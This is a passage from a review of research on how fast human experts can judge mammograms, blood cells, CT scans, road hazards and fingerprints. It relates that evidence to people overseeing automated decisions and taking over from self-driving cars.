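Twenty of the 23 readers scored above 0.5 on the images with no visible sign, most of them by a small margin. Brennan and colleagues also found that readers' ratings did not depend on the size of the lesion or its distance from the centre of the screen. If readers were catching sight of the lesion, their ratings should have depended on both. This check was fairly weak because it used the average ratings of only the two best readers.

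In *Detecting the "gist" of breast cancer in mammograms*, Evans, Culpan and Wolfe (2019) tested 59 readers in four groups on mammograms taken three years before the cancer became visible. American radiologists, British radiologists and British radiographers, who read mammograms but are not doctors, all had a d′ of 0.21 or 0.22. The radiographers' result suggests that the skill comes from looking at many mammograms rather than from wider medical knowledge. In these three groups, people who had read more cases in the past year did better, but years of experience made no measurable difference.

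The fourth group, 18 American radiologists, saw the early mammograms mixed in with visible cancers, as they would in a clinic. They recognised the visible cancers (d′ 0.88) but could not reliably pick out the early ones (d′ 0.13). Evans and colleagues then separately analysed the six who worked only in breast imaging and read 6,000 to 8,000 mammograms a year. These six had a d′ of 1.0 for the early images, nearly as high as for the visible cancers. For the group average to be 0.13, the other twelve must have averaged about −0.3, meaning they rated the women who later developed cancer as healthier than the healthy women. This split is odd, and the subgroup was chosen after the results were in, so the finding needs a new test with readers selected in advance.

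A d′ of 0.2 is far too low for diagnosis. A clinic that flagged 10% of healthy women on this basis would flag only about 14% of those who later developed cancer. Both teams instead suggest using the first impression as a risk factor, as doctors already use breast density to decide who needs closer monitoring. Brennan and colleagues propose flashing each mammogram for half a second before the normal reading and recording the reader's response. If the response was "abnormal" but the full reading found nothing, the clinic could send the image to a second reader.

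Software may be a more practical way to use these early signs. The ASCO Post's *Can AI Provide an Early Alert for Breast Cancer Before Diagnosis* (2026) describes a retrospective study of three AI systems for reading mammograms. Fredrik Strand, one of the study's senior authors, estimates that about 20% of breast cancers show signs that AI can detect around six years before diagnosis.

### The dispute about location

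Carrigan and colleagues doubted that readers can detect a tumour with no idea where it is. They pointed out that a score not significantly above chance does not prove that readers were guessing, since a small experiment can miss a real effect. They also thought the scoring might hide what readers knew, because a reader who clicks just outside a lesion gets the same score as one who clicks on the far side of the breast.

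Their own experiment had twelve experienced readers and 160 images of single breasts, half of which contained one mass. The readers reported whether there was a mass, then clicked where they thought it was. A random click would have landed on the mass 4.4% of the time.

| Breast tissue | Exposure | d′ | Reported and clicked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low density | 250 ms | 2.4 | 35% |
| Low density | 1,000 ms | 2.3 | 55% |
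| High density | 250 ms | 0.4 | 11% |
| High density | 1,000 ms | 0.8 | 24% |

All four localisation scores were above chance. Allowing a margin around each mass raised the score for dense breasts at 250 milliseconds from 11% to 20%, while chance rose to 9%, so some of the misses were near misses. In others, the reader clicked on a harmless feature that looked like a mass, and so correctly answered "mass" but for the wrong reason.

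The results are probably stronger than they look. Carrigan and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of the masses that readers detected, but each one matches a whole number out of the 240 masses shown in that condition (26 out of 240 is 10.83%, for example). This suggests that they are shares of all the masses, including those that readers missed. If so, random clicking after a correct report would have scored below 4.4%.

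Lucky guesses are another complication. Imagine a reader who detects a mass only by seeing where it is, and otherwise sometimes guesses "mass". If H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of masses that this reader reports by luck is

lucky hits = F × (1 − H) / (1 − F)

A reader who reports a mass in 40% of the images that contain one and in 25% of normal images has a d′ of about 0.4, like the readers of dense breasts at 250 milliseconds. By the formula, this reader reports 0.25 × 0.60 / 0.75, or 20%, of masses by guessing, which is half of their hits. The clicks that follow these guesses will mostly be wrong, even though the reader knew the location of every mass they really saw. Carrigan and colleagues found no more wrong clicks in dense breasts than this kind of guessing would produce.

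Guessing cannot explain the 2016 results as easily. At a d′ of 1.16 with no bias, a reader would report 72% of lesions and wrongly report one in 28% of normal breasts, and would get only 11% of the lesions right by luck. If the reader had seen where all the other reported lesions were, they would have clicked on about 61% of the lesions instead of scoring near 6%. Near misses can't easily explain the score of 21% either, because the target areas in that experiment already covered 18% of the breast on average.

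The type of lesion is a better explanation. Carrigan and colleagues used only distinct masses, averaging 27 millimetres across, whereas the 2016 images had smaller abnormalities and included architectural distortions, which have no clear edge to click on. In low-density breasts, many of the masses were plainly visible, so readers could spot a lump without having to sense that something was wrong with the tissue. For these breasts, they did nearly as well in a quarter of a second as radiologists do in free viewing.

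A second experiment, in *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* (Carrigan, Curby and colleagues, 2019), tested whether radiologists pick up a nodule's location without being asked to report it. Twenty-six radiologists saw a chest X-ray for 200 milliseconds, then a faint grey dot on the left or right. They only had to press a key when they saw the dot, and the X-ray was irrelevant to the task. They responded about 6 milliseconds faster when the X-ray had a nodule on the same side as the dot, as if the nodule had drawn their attention there. People without radiological training showed no such effect.

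This evidence is weak, because the data were only about twice as likely if the effect was real as if it was not (a Bayes factor of 1.85). With the X-rays upside down, radiologists were slightly slower when the nodule and the dot were on the same side, which nobody had predicted. Even if the effect is real, it shows only that the radiologists had registered which half of the chest contained the nodule.

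The two sides may be studying different things. Carrigan and colleagues accept that a lesion-free breast has no mass to locate, so their results do not contradict the evidence for a change in overall texture. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* likewise concludes that there are probably two kinds of first impression, one of which comes from a particular place. Settling this would take one experiment with obvious masses, subtle masses and diffuse changes, all scored the same way.

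The practical difference for an overseer is modest. After seeing an image for 250 milliseconds, readers in the 2018 experiment reported and correctly clicked on only about a third of the easiest masses and about one in nine of the subtle ones.

### Separating the two contributions

If both kinds of information contribute to the same judgement, a hit rate alone cannot show how much comes from each. Park, Azer and colleagues (2023), in *Contributions of global and local processing on medical image perception*, tried to separate them by asking people how confident they were. They assumed that the overall impression varies in strength, as in ordinary signal detection, while identifying a particular lesion is all or nothing. In its standard form, a model of this kind gives:

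hit rate = L + (1 − L) × Φ(d′ − λ)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−λ)

L is the share of abnormal images in which the observer identifies the lesion outright. In the rest, the observer relies on the overall impression, with sensitivity d′ and criterion λ. Increasing either L or d′ raises the hit rate, but each changes the shape of the curve of hits against false alarms differently, so researchers can estimate them separately from the confidence ratings.

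Thirteen people experienced in reading medical images and 13 with little or no experience viewed 40 mammograms. Each image appeared for 500 milliseconds and then again for 2,500, and participants rated it after each exposure. For the overall impression, the experienced group's d′ averaged 0.47 across the two exposures, compared with 0.32 for the other group. On the second look, the experienced group's L rose by 0.11, so they identified the lesion in roughly another 11% of abnormal images, but their d′ hardly changed. This fits the idea that the overall impression is complete within half a second and that further looking mainly helps people find particular lesions.

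However, participants never had to point to anything. The "local" part of the score is the part that was all-or-nothing, and Park and colleagues infer that it reflects finding a lesion. Their "normal" images contained benign masses or calcifications, so participants had to tell harmless lesions from cancerous ones rather than notice that a healthy-looking breast is not quite healthy. With only 40 images and 13 people in each group, the estimates also depend heavily on the model being right.

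### Errors that look normal

All of this evidence concerns disease, which changes how tissue looks in ways that radiologists have seen thousands of times. An automated system can make mistakes that cause no such familiar change. None of these experiments tested people on the errors of an automated system, so what follows is an inference from how the skill seems to work.

When the software in the emergency department misses a haemorrhage, the blood is still visible on the scan, and a radiologist could react to it at a glance. But if the software retrieves yesterday's scan instead of today's, and the patient only started bleeding today, the scan looks normal and "no bleed" is the correct reading of it. A glance at the image gives the radiologist no reason for unease, so they have to read the date in the corner to catch the error.

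Many decisions outside medicine are probably more like the wrong scan than the missed bleed. If a system refuses someone a benefit because it used the wrong income figure, the refusal has the same layout and wording as a correct one. An official who has approved thousands of these decisions may quickly notice a missing page or a garbled paragraph. But to catch the wrong income, the official has to compare the figure with the applicant's payslip, however practised they are at glancing at the form.

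## What longer viewing adds

An official checking an income figure against a payslip needs time to find and read both numbers. A radiologist also needs time to search a scan, and searching improves accuracy a lot. In Kundel and Nodine's chest X-ray experiment, d′ rose from 1.0 to 2.5 with longer viewing. For a reader with no bias towards either answer, that means missing 11% of abnormal X-rays instead of 31%. For mammograms, Raat and colleagues compare a d′ of about 1 after 250 milliseconds with 1.9 in free viewing, which for the same kind of reader means missing 17% of abnormal cases instead of about 31%.

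The mammogram figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. The comparison may also understate the gain from longer viewing, because the full rating scale in the 2013 experiment implied a d′ closer to 0.5 for the brief glimpse.

Readers spend much of the extra time moving their eyes. People see fine detail only in the centre of their view, so a reader has to look at one place after another, compare each with its surroundings or, in a mammogram, with the other breast, and decide whether it matters. This decision can take longer than finding the place. In eye-tracking work on chest X-rays, radiologists spent an average of 0.51 seconds looking at tumour-free regions, 2.76 seconds on tumours they reported, and 2.44 seconds on regions with tumours they missed. They had looked long and directly at about 65% of the missed tumours, so in those cases they had found the right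 place and then wrongly dismissed it.

*Time course of perception and decision making during mammographic interpretation* (Nodine, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, 2002) found that specialists detected most breast lesions within 25 seconds, while trainees took longer. Searching beyond that point turned up few new lesions and made errors more likely, perhaps because the features that attract attention late in a search are often harmless.

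### A curve for accuracy over time

Psychologists often describe this pattern with a time-accuracy function, which gives d′ for each viewing time t:

d′(t) = λ × [1 − exp(−(t − δ)/τ)] for t greater than δ, and 0 before that

The intercept, δ, is the time before the observer has any useful evidence. The ceiling, λ, is the d′ the observer would reach with unlimited time. The time constant, τ, describes how slowly performance approaches the ceiling. *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction*, which applies the function to language processing, explains that performance reaches about 63% of the ceiling one time constant after the intercept. Each further time constant closes 63% of the remaining gap. Liechty (2019), in *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, fits the same curve to the performance of people screening X-rayed bags.

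The table shows three invented overseers, all with a δ of 0.15 seconds.

| Viewing time | λ 2.5, τ 1 s | Low ceiling: λ 1.2, τ 0.5 s | Slow rise: λ 2.5, τ 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 s | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 s | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 10 s | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The first overseer improves a lot between half a second and two seconds, and hardly at all after five. The other two have the same d′ at two seconds, so a manager who tested them only at that speed would think they had the same problem. With ten seconds and no bias, the slow overseer would stop about 88% of faulty decisions, while the one with the low ceiling would stop only 73%.

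An overseer who is accurate but slow needs more time per case, which means fewer cases or more staff. Other overseers miss errors however long they look, and they might instead need training, a sharper image or information that isn't on the screen. For example, when software retrieves yesterday's head scan instead of today's, a radiologist who looks only at the brain will never catch the error. Showing the scan's date beside the software's verdict would help more than another minute with the image.

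Testers have to measure performance at several speeds to tell whether people have a lower maximum accuracy or just take longer to reach the same one. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, describes an experiment that did this with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. People with high and low working memory capacity had to identify the middle letter in a row while ignoring the distracting letters around it. Both groups were near chance at the fastest speeds and seemed to reach the same maximum accuracy, but the low-capacity group took longer to get there. A test at only one intermediate deadline would have made the low-capacity group look less able.

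*Lung lesions*, Oestmann's 1988 experiment with chest X-rays, shows both effects. It compared obvious and subtle cancers at a fixed false-alarm rate of 20%. The d′ values here come from the equal-width formula.

| Type of lung cancer | Detected at 0.25 s | d′ | Detected with unlimited time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 70% | 1.4 | 98% | 2.9 |
| Subtle | 30% | 0.3 | 74% | 1.5 |

After a quarter of a second, readers had reached nearly half of their eventual d′ for obvious cancers, but only about a fifth for subtle ones. With subtle cancers, d′ therefore seems to rise more slowly and level off at a lower value. Given more time, readers caught more than twice as many subtle cancers but still missed 26% of them.

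### More time without a search

Raat and colleagues tested whether longer viewing in itself improves radiologists' first impressions of mammograms. Sixteen radiologists saw each mammogram for 500 milliseconds. A separate group of 11 could look for as long as they liked, but the researchers told them to go by their gut feeling and not to search for abnormalities.

Radiologists with unlimited time took an average of 5.5 seconds to view and rate an image, about ten times as long as the other group saw each image. Their d′ was higher (p = 0.010), but their AUC was not reliably higher (p = 0.197). Only the AUC uses the whole rating scale, so the two results might differ because the groups used the slider differently. Raat and colleagues conclude that extra time had no consistent effect.

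The experiment could have missed a modest benefit from longer viewing. It compared small groups of different people, tested a year apart. The 500-millisecond group saw images of both breasts, while the group with unlimited time saw only one. The Bayes factors did not clearly favour either a benefit or no benefit.

Even a firm finding of no effect would be compatible with the large gains in free viewing. Free viewing helps mainly because people search, and Raat and colleagues had asked their readers not to. In addition, half of the abnormal images in the timing comparison came from women who developed cancer two or three years later. These images had no visible lesion, so searching them could not have helped much. The result fits Park and colleagues' finding that a second, longer look helped people identify lesions but left their overall impression almost unchanged.

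The accuracy of a reader's first impression seems to level off within about half a second, at a low level. Searching can lead to higher accuracy but takes longer. An overseer with five seconds may therefore gain little from looking at the whole case the entire time, and more from checking the places where a serious error is most likely.

The readers may have done some searching. They spent an average of 6.2 seconds on subtle cancers and 4.8 seconds on the early images with nothing to find. Raat and colleagues suggest that, without a time limit, some readers began looking for a visible lesion.

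### How a deadline changes the decision

Under a deadline, observers have to choose when to stop looking and answer. Evidence-accumulation models describe that choice.

The idea draws heavily on Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions. Suppose a factory inspector must accept or reject a batch of products. The inspector checks one item at a time, rather than a fixed number, and stops once the evidence is strong enough either way. Each check takes time, so the inspector wants to make as few as possible while keeping the risk of a wrong decision acceptable. Heitz traces how psychologists adapted this approach to explain people's choices. In their version, an observer takes in noisy evidence until the accumulated evidence reaches one of two thresholds.

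The diffusion model is a widely used version. Its drift rate is the average speed at which evidence builds up towards the correct answer. The threshold represents caution, or how much evidence the person requires before answering, and the starting point represents any leaning towards one answer before the evidence arrives. With no such leaning, and with a drift rate v, a distance b to each threshold and noise s, the model gives:

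share correct = 1 / (1 + exp(−2vb/s²))

average decision time = (b/v) × tanh(vb/s²)

In an invented example where v and s are both 1, a threshold of 1 gives 88% correct answers in an average of 0.76 seconds. Halving the threshold gives 73% in 0.23 seconds, because the person sees just as well but decides while chance still strongly affects the evidence. Doubling the original threshold gives 98% in 1.9 seconds.

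In a review of the model, Ratcliff and McKoon describe how instructions to be fast or accurate change the amount of evidence people require. People also lower this threshold even when they have no deadline. Heitz cites experiments in which people decided faster and less accurately when the pause between an answer and the next case was shortened, because a quicker pace let them earn more rewards overall. A long queue could affect an overseer similarly. But lower caution may not be the whole explanation, because some experiments suggest that time pressure also changes how efficiently people take in evidence.

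### Pathologists with one second per cell

*The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes* (Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues, 2018) applied the diffusion model to medical images. Students and pathologists saw single white blood cells and had to pick out blasts, immature cells associated with acute leukaemia. Everyone first had training and practice. In some blocks of trials they had five seconds and were told to be accurate. In others they had one second, and a late answer brought up the message "Too Slow!" The one-second limit was close to the median time three expert raters had taken to classify a cell.

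| Group analysed | d′ with 5 s | d′ with 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 34 students | 1.45 | 1.22 |
| 10 pathologists, fewer than four blood-pathology rotations | 2.22 | 1.86 |
| 8 pathologists, four or more rotations | 2.73 | 2.50 |

Only the students' drop was statistically reliable. But the pathologists' drops were at least as large, and with only eight or ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The more experienced pathologists still did better in one second than the students did in five.

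According to the diffusion model, both students and pathologists became less cautious under the deadline. The evidence is less clear-cut for the pathologists. Fitting the model requires errors, and they made almost none on easy cells when they had five seconds, so Trueblood and colleagues fitted that condition using only the hard cells.

In a third type of block, a red dot appeared before half of the images to signal that the next cell was probably a blast. Participants knew that the dot was right 65% of the time. It did not change d′, but in the model it moved both groups' starting points slightly towards "blast", meaning that participants, including the pathologists, began leaning towards that answer before they saw the cell.

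The one-second limit did fairly little harm, but that probably depends on the task. Each image showed one cell, so nobody had to search for it. Trueblood and colleagues cite a study of laboratory staff who screened whole slides with help from an automated system. When screening time fell from 5 minutes to 3.7 minutes per slide, the false-negative rate rose from 3.8% to 7.0%. In a simulated baggage-screening experiment, people told to favour speed looked at fewer places, spent less time looking, and more often failed to look at the target.

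### Reading scans at double speed

A pilot experiment published in 2015 comes closer to a radiologist's normal work. The researchers chose 53 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, graded them by difficulty and measured how long five experienced radiologists usually took to report such scans. Each radiologist then read 12 scans at normal speed and 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed.

At normal speed, the five radiologists made six major misses in 60 reports (10%). At double speed they made 16 in 60 (about 27%), and four of the five did worse. At these rates, a radiologist who kept up the faster pace would, per hour, report twice as many scans and make more than five times as many major misses. The size of the increase in the miss rate is very uncertain, because even if all 120 reports were independent, it could plausibly be from about 3 to 30 percentage points.

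In *An investigation to ascertain whether or not time pressure influences the accuracy*, Whitaker and Cox found no loss of accuracy under time pressure. They divided 21 final-year radiography students into three groups and asked them to check 30 X-rays, mostly of limbs, for fractures and dislocations. Average accuracy was 83% with 15 seconds per image, 78% with 30 seconds and 75% with no limit. These differences could easily have been due to chance. Each group had only seven students, and people who finished early may have distracted the unlimited group by leaving.

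The two pilot studies need not conflict. Fifteen seconds may be enough to get close to the best achievable performance on a single wrist X-ray. An abdominal CT scan contains many images and organs, so halving the viewing time is more likely to stop people while their performance is still improving.

Hospital records have not settled whether reporting speed affects errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a retrospective comparison of reports that contained discrepancies with control reports. The 27 CT reports with discrepancies took 25.8 minutes on average, against 25.0 for the controls. For 30 X-ray reports, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. Reading times varied so much that the comparison could have missed a difference of several minutes for CT.

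Such comparisons can also hide any harm from hurrying, because radiologists choose how long to spend on each case, and difficult cases both take longer and lead to more mistakes. In one experiment with mammograms, wrong decisions took longer than correct ones. To measure the effect of speed, researchers have to assign it, as the 2015 pilot did, but such experiments tend to be small. In Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, Muroff and Berlin object to drawing conclusions about all radiology practices from a few radiologists reading a limited number of scans.

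Time pressure may also change which mistakes people make. Whitaker and Cox describe an experiment by Edwards in which 14 radiologists read three batches of 30 images at different speeds. The radiologists raised fewer false alarms under pressure, which could mean they had become less willing to report a problem. Nearly all coped with half their usual time, but they said they could not have kept up that pace.

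## Quick judgement outside medicine: road hazards, fingerprints and faces

In the medical experiments, people judged an image but did not have to act on it. Someone supervising a self-driving car has to notice a hazard and then avoid it in the time the car's speed allows. Researchers have measured both steps in drivers, so driving is a useful test of whether a glance is enough to act on.

### How long a driver has to look

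Wolfe, Seppelt and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Holistic Perception and Evasion of Road Hazards*, measured how much drivers need to see before they can spot a hazard and steer round it. They collected about 500 eight-second dashcam videos. Around half showed hazards that led to a collision or a near miss, such as a moose running into the road or a sheet of ice flying off a car roof. The others showed similar roads without a hazard.

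MIT News' *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards* describes an experiment in which 49 people sat in front of a large screen with a toy steering wheel and pedals. They saw a burst of visual noise, a snippet of video and more noise, then pressed the brake if they had seen a hazard or the accelerator if they hadn't. The snippets started at 750 milliseconds, then got slightly shorter after each correct answer and slightly longer after each mistake. In a second task, the video stopped at the moment the real driver had begun to react, and participants turned the wheel left or right to avoid the hazard.

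| Age of drivers | Viewing time needed to detect a hazard | Viewing time needed to choose a way round it |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25 | 220 ms | 388 ms |
| 55–69 | 403 ms | 605 ms |

These times measure only how long the road was on the screen. They are not reaction times, because they leave out any thinking after the picture vanished and the time it took to move a hand or foot. MIT News writes that people need about 390 to 600 milliseconds to "detect and react", which is easy to misread. In the same article, MIT News also reports that the experiment did not time looking up from a phone or turning a wheel, and that drivers already watching the road take about 1.5 seconds to physically avoid a hazard after detecting it.

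A driver who sees the road for exactly the time these figures give will still be wrong some of the time, because a procedure that shortens the clip after every correct answer settles around the length at which people begin to fail.

Even so, the drivers could tell roughly where the hazard was, which they needed to know to steer the right way. Most radiologists could not locate an abnormality after a glimpse. A moose is large and familiar and stands out from the road, so it is more like the obvious breast masses that readers could sometimes locate than a faint change in tissue.

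An earlier experiment suggests that people start to make sense of a road even sooner. Wolfe, Fridman and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Roadway in the Blink of an Eye*, showed 27 people online clips of driving around Boston that lasted between 100 milliseconds and four seconds. Participants then saw two still pictures from later in the drive and chose the one that came first. After a clip of only 100 milliseconds, they did better when the two pictures were further apart in time, which was not the case without a clip, so they must have taken some information from it. Longer clips helped more, and the researchers warn that 100 milliseconds is nowhere near enough for safe driving.

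When people glance at the road matters, as well as how long they look. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *When do real road hazards become predictable?*, showed 24 young drivers 360-millisecond excerpts from 174 videos of collisions and near misses. The drivers clicked where they expected the hazard. The excerpts came from two seconds before the first visible sign of trouble, half a second before it, the moment it appeared, or just before the real driver responded. Accuracy rose at every step, with the largest gain between the first two.

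Part of that gain could come from familiarity, because the drivers saw excerpts from the same videos in successive blocks. But the result makes sense, because even an overseer with good eyesight may see very little worth reporting if they glance at the road two seconds too early.

### How long it takes to know what is around the car

Other researchers have found that drivers need many seconds to gain situation awareness, which is knowing what is present, what it means and what will happen next.

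In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated videos of a three-lane motorway, seen from the driver's seat. Each video lasted between 1 and 20 seconds and included four or six other cars, some visible only in the mirrors. After each video, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road from memory and marked each as slower than their own car, faster, or the same speed.

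| What participants had to reproduce | When longer videos stopped helping |
|---|---|
| The lanes the cars were in | 3 s |
| The number of cars | 7 s |
| The positions of the cars | 12 s |
| Their relative speeds | Still improving at 20 s |

Judging speed takes longest because a driver has to find a car before watching how it moves. The experiment also made speeds unusually hard to judge, because every car was travelling within 9 km/h of the participant's own speed. A car that is 4.5 km/h faster gains just over a metre in one second, but 25 metres in 20 seconds. Drivers would presumably notice a car closing at 50 km/h much sooner, so the 20-second figure is not a general minimum for judging speed.

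The test also depended on memory and on turning a driver's view into a map, which real driving does not require. This probably made people look less aware than they were.

Participants' views on whether the videos were long enough did not reliably predict how well they rebuilt the scene. An organisation that asks its overseers whether they have enough time may therefore learn little about how well they are doing.

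### Why both sets of figures can be right

In the experiments with very short clips, participants answered one question about a hazard that was already visible. To rebuild the traffic, participants had to find every car, including harmless ones and ones behind them, and judge speeds, which a single frame cannot show. A driver can notice a moose in the road long before knowing how fast the van in the left-hand mirror is going.

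Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) tested the two abilities together in *Take over!*. They showed 32 students animated clips from a car travelling at 100 km/h. In 16 of the 28 clips, a car ahead had stopped and was too close to avoid by braking. In some clips, cars alongside blocked one or both of the other lanes, so steering into a blocked lane would have caused another collision. Participants chose whether to steer left, steer right, only brake or do nothing, and then rebuilt the scene from memory.

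After one second, participants chose poorly. With three to nine seconds, they chose correctly in about 75–80% of the clips with a hazard and about 95% of those without one. Having more than three seconds hardly improved their choices in the clips with a hazard, perhaps because the cars blocking the neighbouring lanes only reached those positions near the end of the clip.

In the paper, 388 of the 512 decisions about hazards were correct. In another 76, the participant braked when steering would have avoided the crash, though braking at least reduces the impact. Participants chose to steer into a blocked lane only 16 times. In the remaining 32 decisions, they chose to do nothing or ran out of time.

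Many participants chose correctly but could not describe the scene afterwards. Of those who correctly steered right when a car blocked the left lane, 31% left that car out when they later rebuilt the scene. Luck cannot explain much of this, because guesses would have split about evenly, but four participants went left and 90 went right. Either they had forgotten the car by the time they rebuilt the scene, or they used information they could not report.

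A driver can therefore avoid an obvious obstacle without full situation awareness. That ability is less reassuring when the danger is not yet obvious, or when the safest response depends on something behind the car.

### From the alert to stable control

If a car hands over control while the driver is reading, the driver has to do more than look at the road. Lu and colleagues' 2017 paper cites a simulator experiment in which drivers took an average of 0.5 seconds after the alert to look up from another task, 1.5 seconds to put their hands on the wheel and about 3 seconds to check the mirrors. Adding the viewing times from the dashcam experiment gives a rough timeline.

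| Time after the alert | What the driver has done | Distance covered at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Looked up from the other task | 14 m |
| 0.7–0.9 s | Seen the road for long enough to detect a hazard | 20–25 m |
| 0.9–1.1 s | Seen it for long enough to choose a way round | 25–31 m |
| 1.5 s | Put hands on the wheel | 42 m |
| 3 s | Checked the mirrors | 83 m |
| Up to 20–40 s | Fully stabilised the car | 560–1,100 m |

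The timeline combines averages from different experiments, and many drivers will be slower. Drivers also choose later than the table suggests, because they keep thinking after they have seen enough to decide. The car may also take a couple of hundred milliseconds to issue the alert.

On average, drivers have their hands on the wheel about a second and a half before they have checked the mirrors, so someone who swerves straight away may not know what is alongside. A visible hazard makes this more likely. In Lu and colleagues' 2020 experiment, 48% of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror at the end of one-second clips with no hazard, but only 10% were when there was a stationary car ahead.

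An alert that also points to the hazard might save time if it points to the right place. *Effects of temporal and spatiotemporal cues on detection of dynamic road hazards* (2021) reports that misleading cues reduced people's accuracy in locating hazards by 11%.

### How much warning is enough

How much warning drivers need depends on what they have to do with it. In one simulator experiment, a car travelling at 45 mph announced "Emergency, automation off" and immediately gave control back to the driver, two, five or eight seconds before roadworks that closed a lane. All 18 drivers who had five or eight seconds steered through safely, but three of the nine who had two seconds went out of their lane.

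In this experiment, six of the nine drivers given two seconds' warning got through safely, although Lu and colleagues later wrote that only a few did. The two-second group steered much less steadily than the others. Before the warning, the drivers had nothing else to do and mostly watched the road. People who had been reading would probably need longer.

Hidden dangers take longer to spot than obvious ones such as cones or an excavator. Researchers test how well people notice them using latent hazards, where there is a clue to danger but no emergency yet, such as a van parked beside a crossing that might hide a pedestrian. In a simulator experiment with 50 people who had been playing a game on a tablet, those with four seconds' notice looked at 29% of the latent hazards and those with six seconds looked at 47%.

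*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016) compared drivers who had four, six, eight or twelve seconds' notice before taking over with drivers who had been in control throughout. Those taking over had spent more than a minute on another task and had been told not to look at the road. Drivers who had been in control throughout detected nearly 40% more hazards than those with four seconds' notice. According to Lu and colleagues' 2017 summary, drivers needed at least eight seconds to match the accuracy of people already in control.

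These experiments recorded where people looked, which is an imperfect measure of what they noticed. *Did you look at the moose?* points out that drivers can notice things at the edge of their vision and can also look directly at something without seeing it. The percentages could therefore be too low or too high.

Shorter notice also leads to rougher driving. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers with five seconds before a collision braked and steered more abruptly than those with seven. In other experiments, drivers could grab the wheel or press the brake about one second after an urgent alert. A carmaker that measured only this response could easily conclude that a second or two is enough warning.

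### When the driver is already watching

Some cars steer themselves but rely on the driver to watch the road and step in without an alert. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 people in a motion simulator on simulated city streets at 30 mph. Each person drove manually and also supervised a car that controlled its own speed and steering. The researchers told them that the automated system could not detect hazards, so they had to take over to avoid a collision.

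Three kinds of hazard required action: a pedestrian crossing from the left, a pedestrian crossing from the right, and an oncoming car turning across the road. Drivers generally looked at these hazards equally early in both modes, but they acted later when they were supervising. The times in the table are measured from the moment each situation became an actual hazard, so a negative number means the average driver acted before that.

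| Hazard | Driving manually | Supervising the automation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | −0.58 s | 0.39 s | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s | 0.66 s | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car | −1.64 s | −0.59 s | 1.05 s |

At 30 mph, the delays equal 9 to 14 metres of road. Drivers were also less likely to respond when supervising than when driving manually if a pedestrian walked towards the road but stopped at the kerb. But when that pedestrian came from the left, they looked earlier when supervising.

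Drivers apparently saw the danger in time but wanted more evidence before they overrode the car. In signal detection terms, that would be a higher criterion, although the experiment did not measure criterion or sensitivity directly. If so, making hazards easier to see would do little to shorten the delay. Overseers would instead need to know that they are allowed to step in before they are sure.

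The setup may have exaggerated the effect. Drivers had instructions to keep the automation on as much as possible, which gave them a reason to wait. The researchers also counted any turn of the wheel by more than two degrees as a response, so some of the early responses during manual driving may have been ordinary steering.

### Joining from a control room

A remote operator, who helps a driverless car from a control room, may know nothing about the car's surroundings until the car requests help, whereas a driver who has been reading in the car at least knows what sort of road it is on. Sometimes the operator only has to give approval. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving shuttle in Texas that stopped for people or objects and waited for a remote operator to authorise a restart.

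The review cites field trials with semi-autonomous vehicles on several kinds of terrain. Operators took about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its planned route had failed, but 162 seconds when it signalled that it needed help and could not specify the problem. This suggests that an alert should explain the problem as well as call for attention. But a problem that the vehicle can't identify is probably harder for a person to diagnose too, so a better message might not have saved the full two minutes or so between these times.

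Operators also receive a poorer view of the scene. A camera image conveys less depth than direct sight, the sound may be poor or missing, and the operator cannot feel the car move. Mutzenich and colleagues cite 50 milliseconds as the longest video delay that still allows useful interaction. However, the car's sensors may show things that a person in the driver's seat would miss.

According to the review, drivers inside the car need 7 to 20 seconds to take in a traffic layout, although in the original experiment most of the improvement came within the first 7 to 12 seconds. The review argues that remote operators are likely to need longer. If they do, it is unrealistic to expect them to prevent an imminent crash. The car has to stop or reach safety by itself first, and it may then block traffic while the operator works out what happened.

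### Fingerprints in two seconds

Comparing fingerprints is more like checking an income figure against a payslip than spotting a moose, because neither print looks wrong by itself and the examiner has to decide whether both came from the same finger. A computer has often chosen the candidate prints. *Beyond minutiae* notes that, as search software improves, the prints it retrieves from police databases look more and more alike, which makes the examiner's job harder.

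Thompson and Tangen (2014), in *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching*, tested 20 qualified examiners with an average of 14 years' experience and 20 students with none. Participants saw pairs of prints for either 2 or 60 seconds, with a scrambled image before and after. A third of the pairs came from the same finger. Another third were similar prints from different people, found by searching the national database. The rest were prints from different people, paired at random.

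The paper gives overall accuracy and the difference that extra time made, which together imply these approximate scores:

| | 2 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 77% | 96% |
| Students | 61% | 68% |

The fingerprint examiners did better with two seconds than students did with a full minute. Most of the examiners had disliked the experiment and said they would not be able to match prints accurately so quickly. Thompson and Tangen treat the results as evidence that the examiners were wrong, but the examiners were partly right, since they made about six times as many errors with two seconds as with sixty.

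The percentages are also less impressive than they look, because two-thirds of the pairs did not match, so someone who answered "no match" every time would have scored 67%. The scores for each type of pair are more informative. They combine both viewing times and are again derived from the averages and differences in the paper.

| Type of pair | Examiners correct | Students correct |
|---|---|---|
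| Same finger | 76% | 75% |
| Different fingers, similar prints | 87% | 45% |
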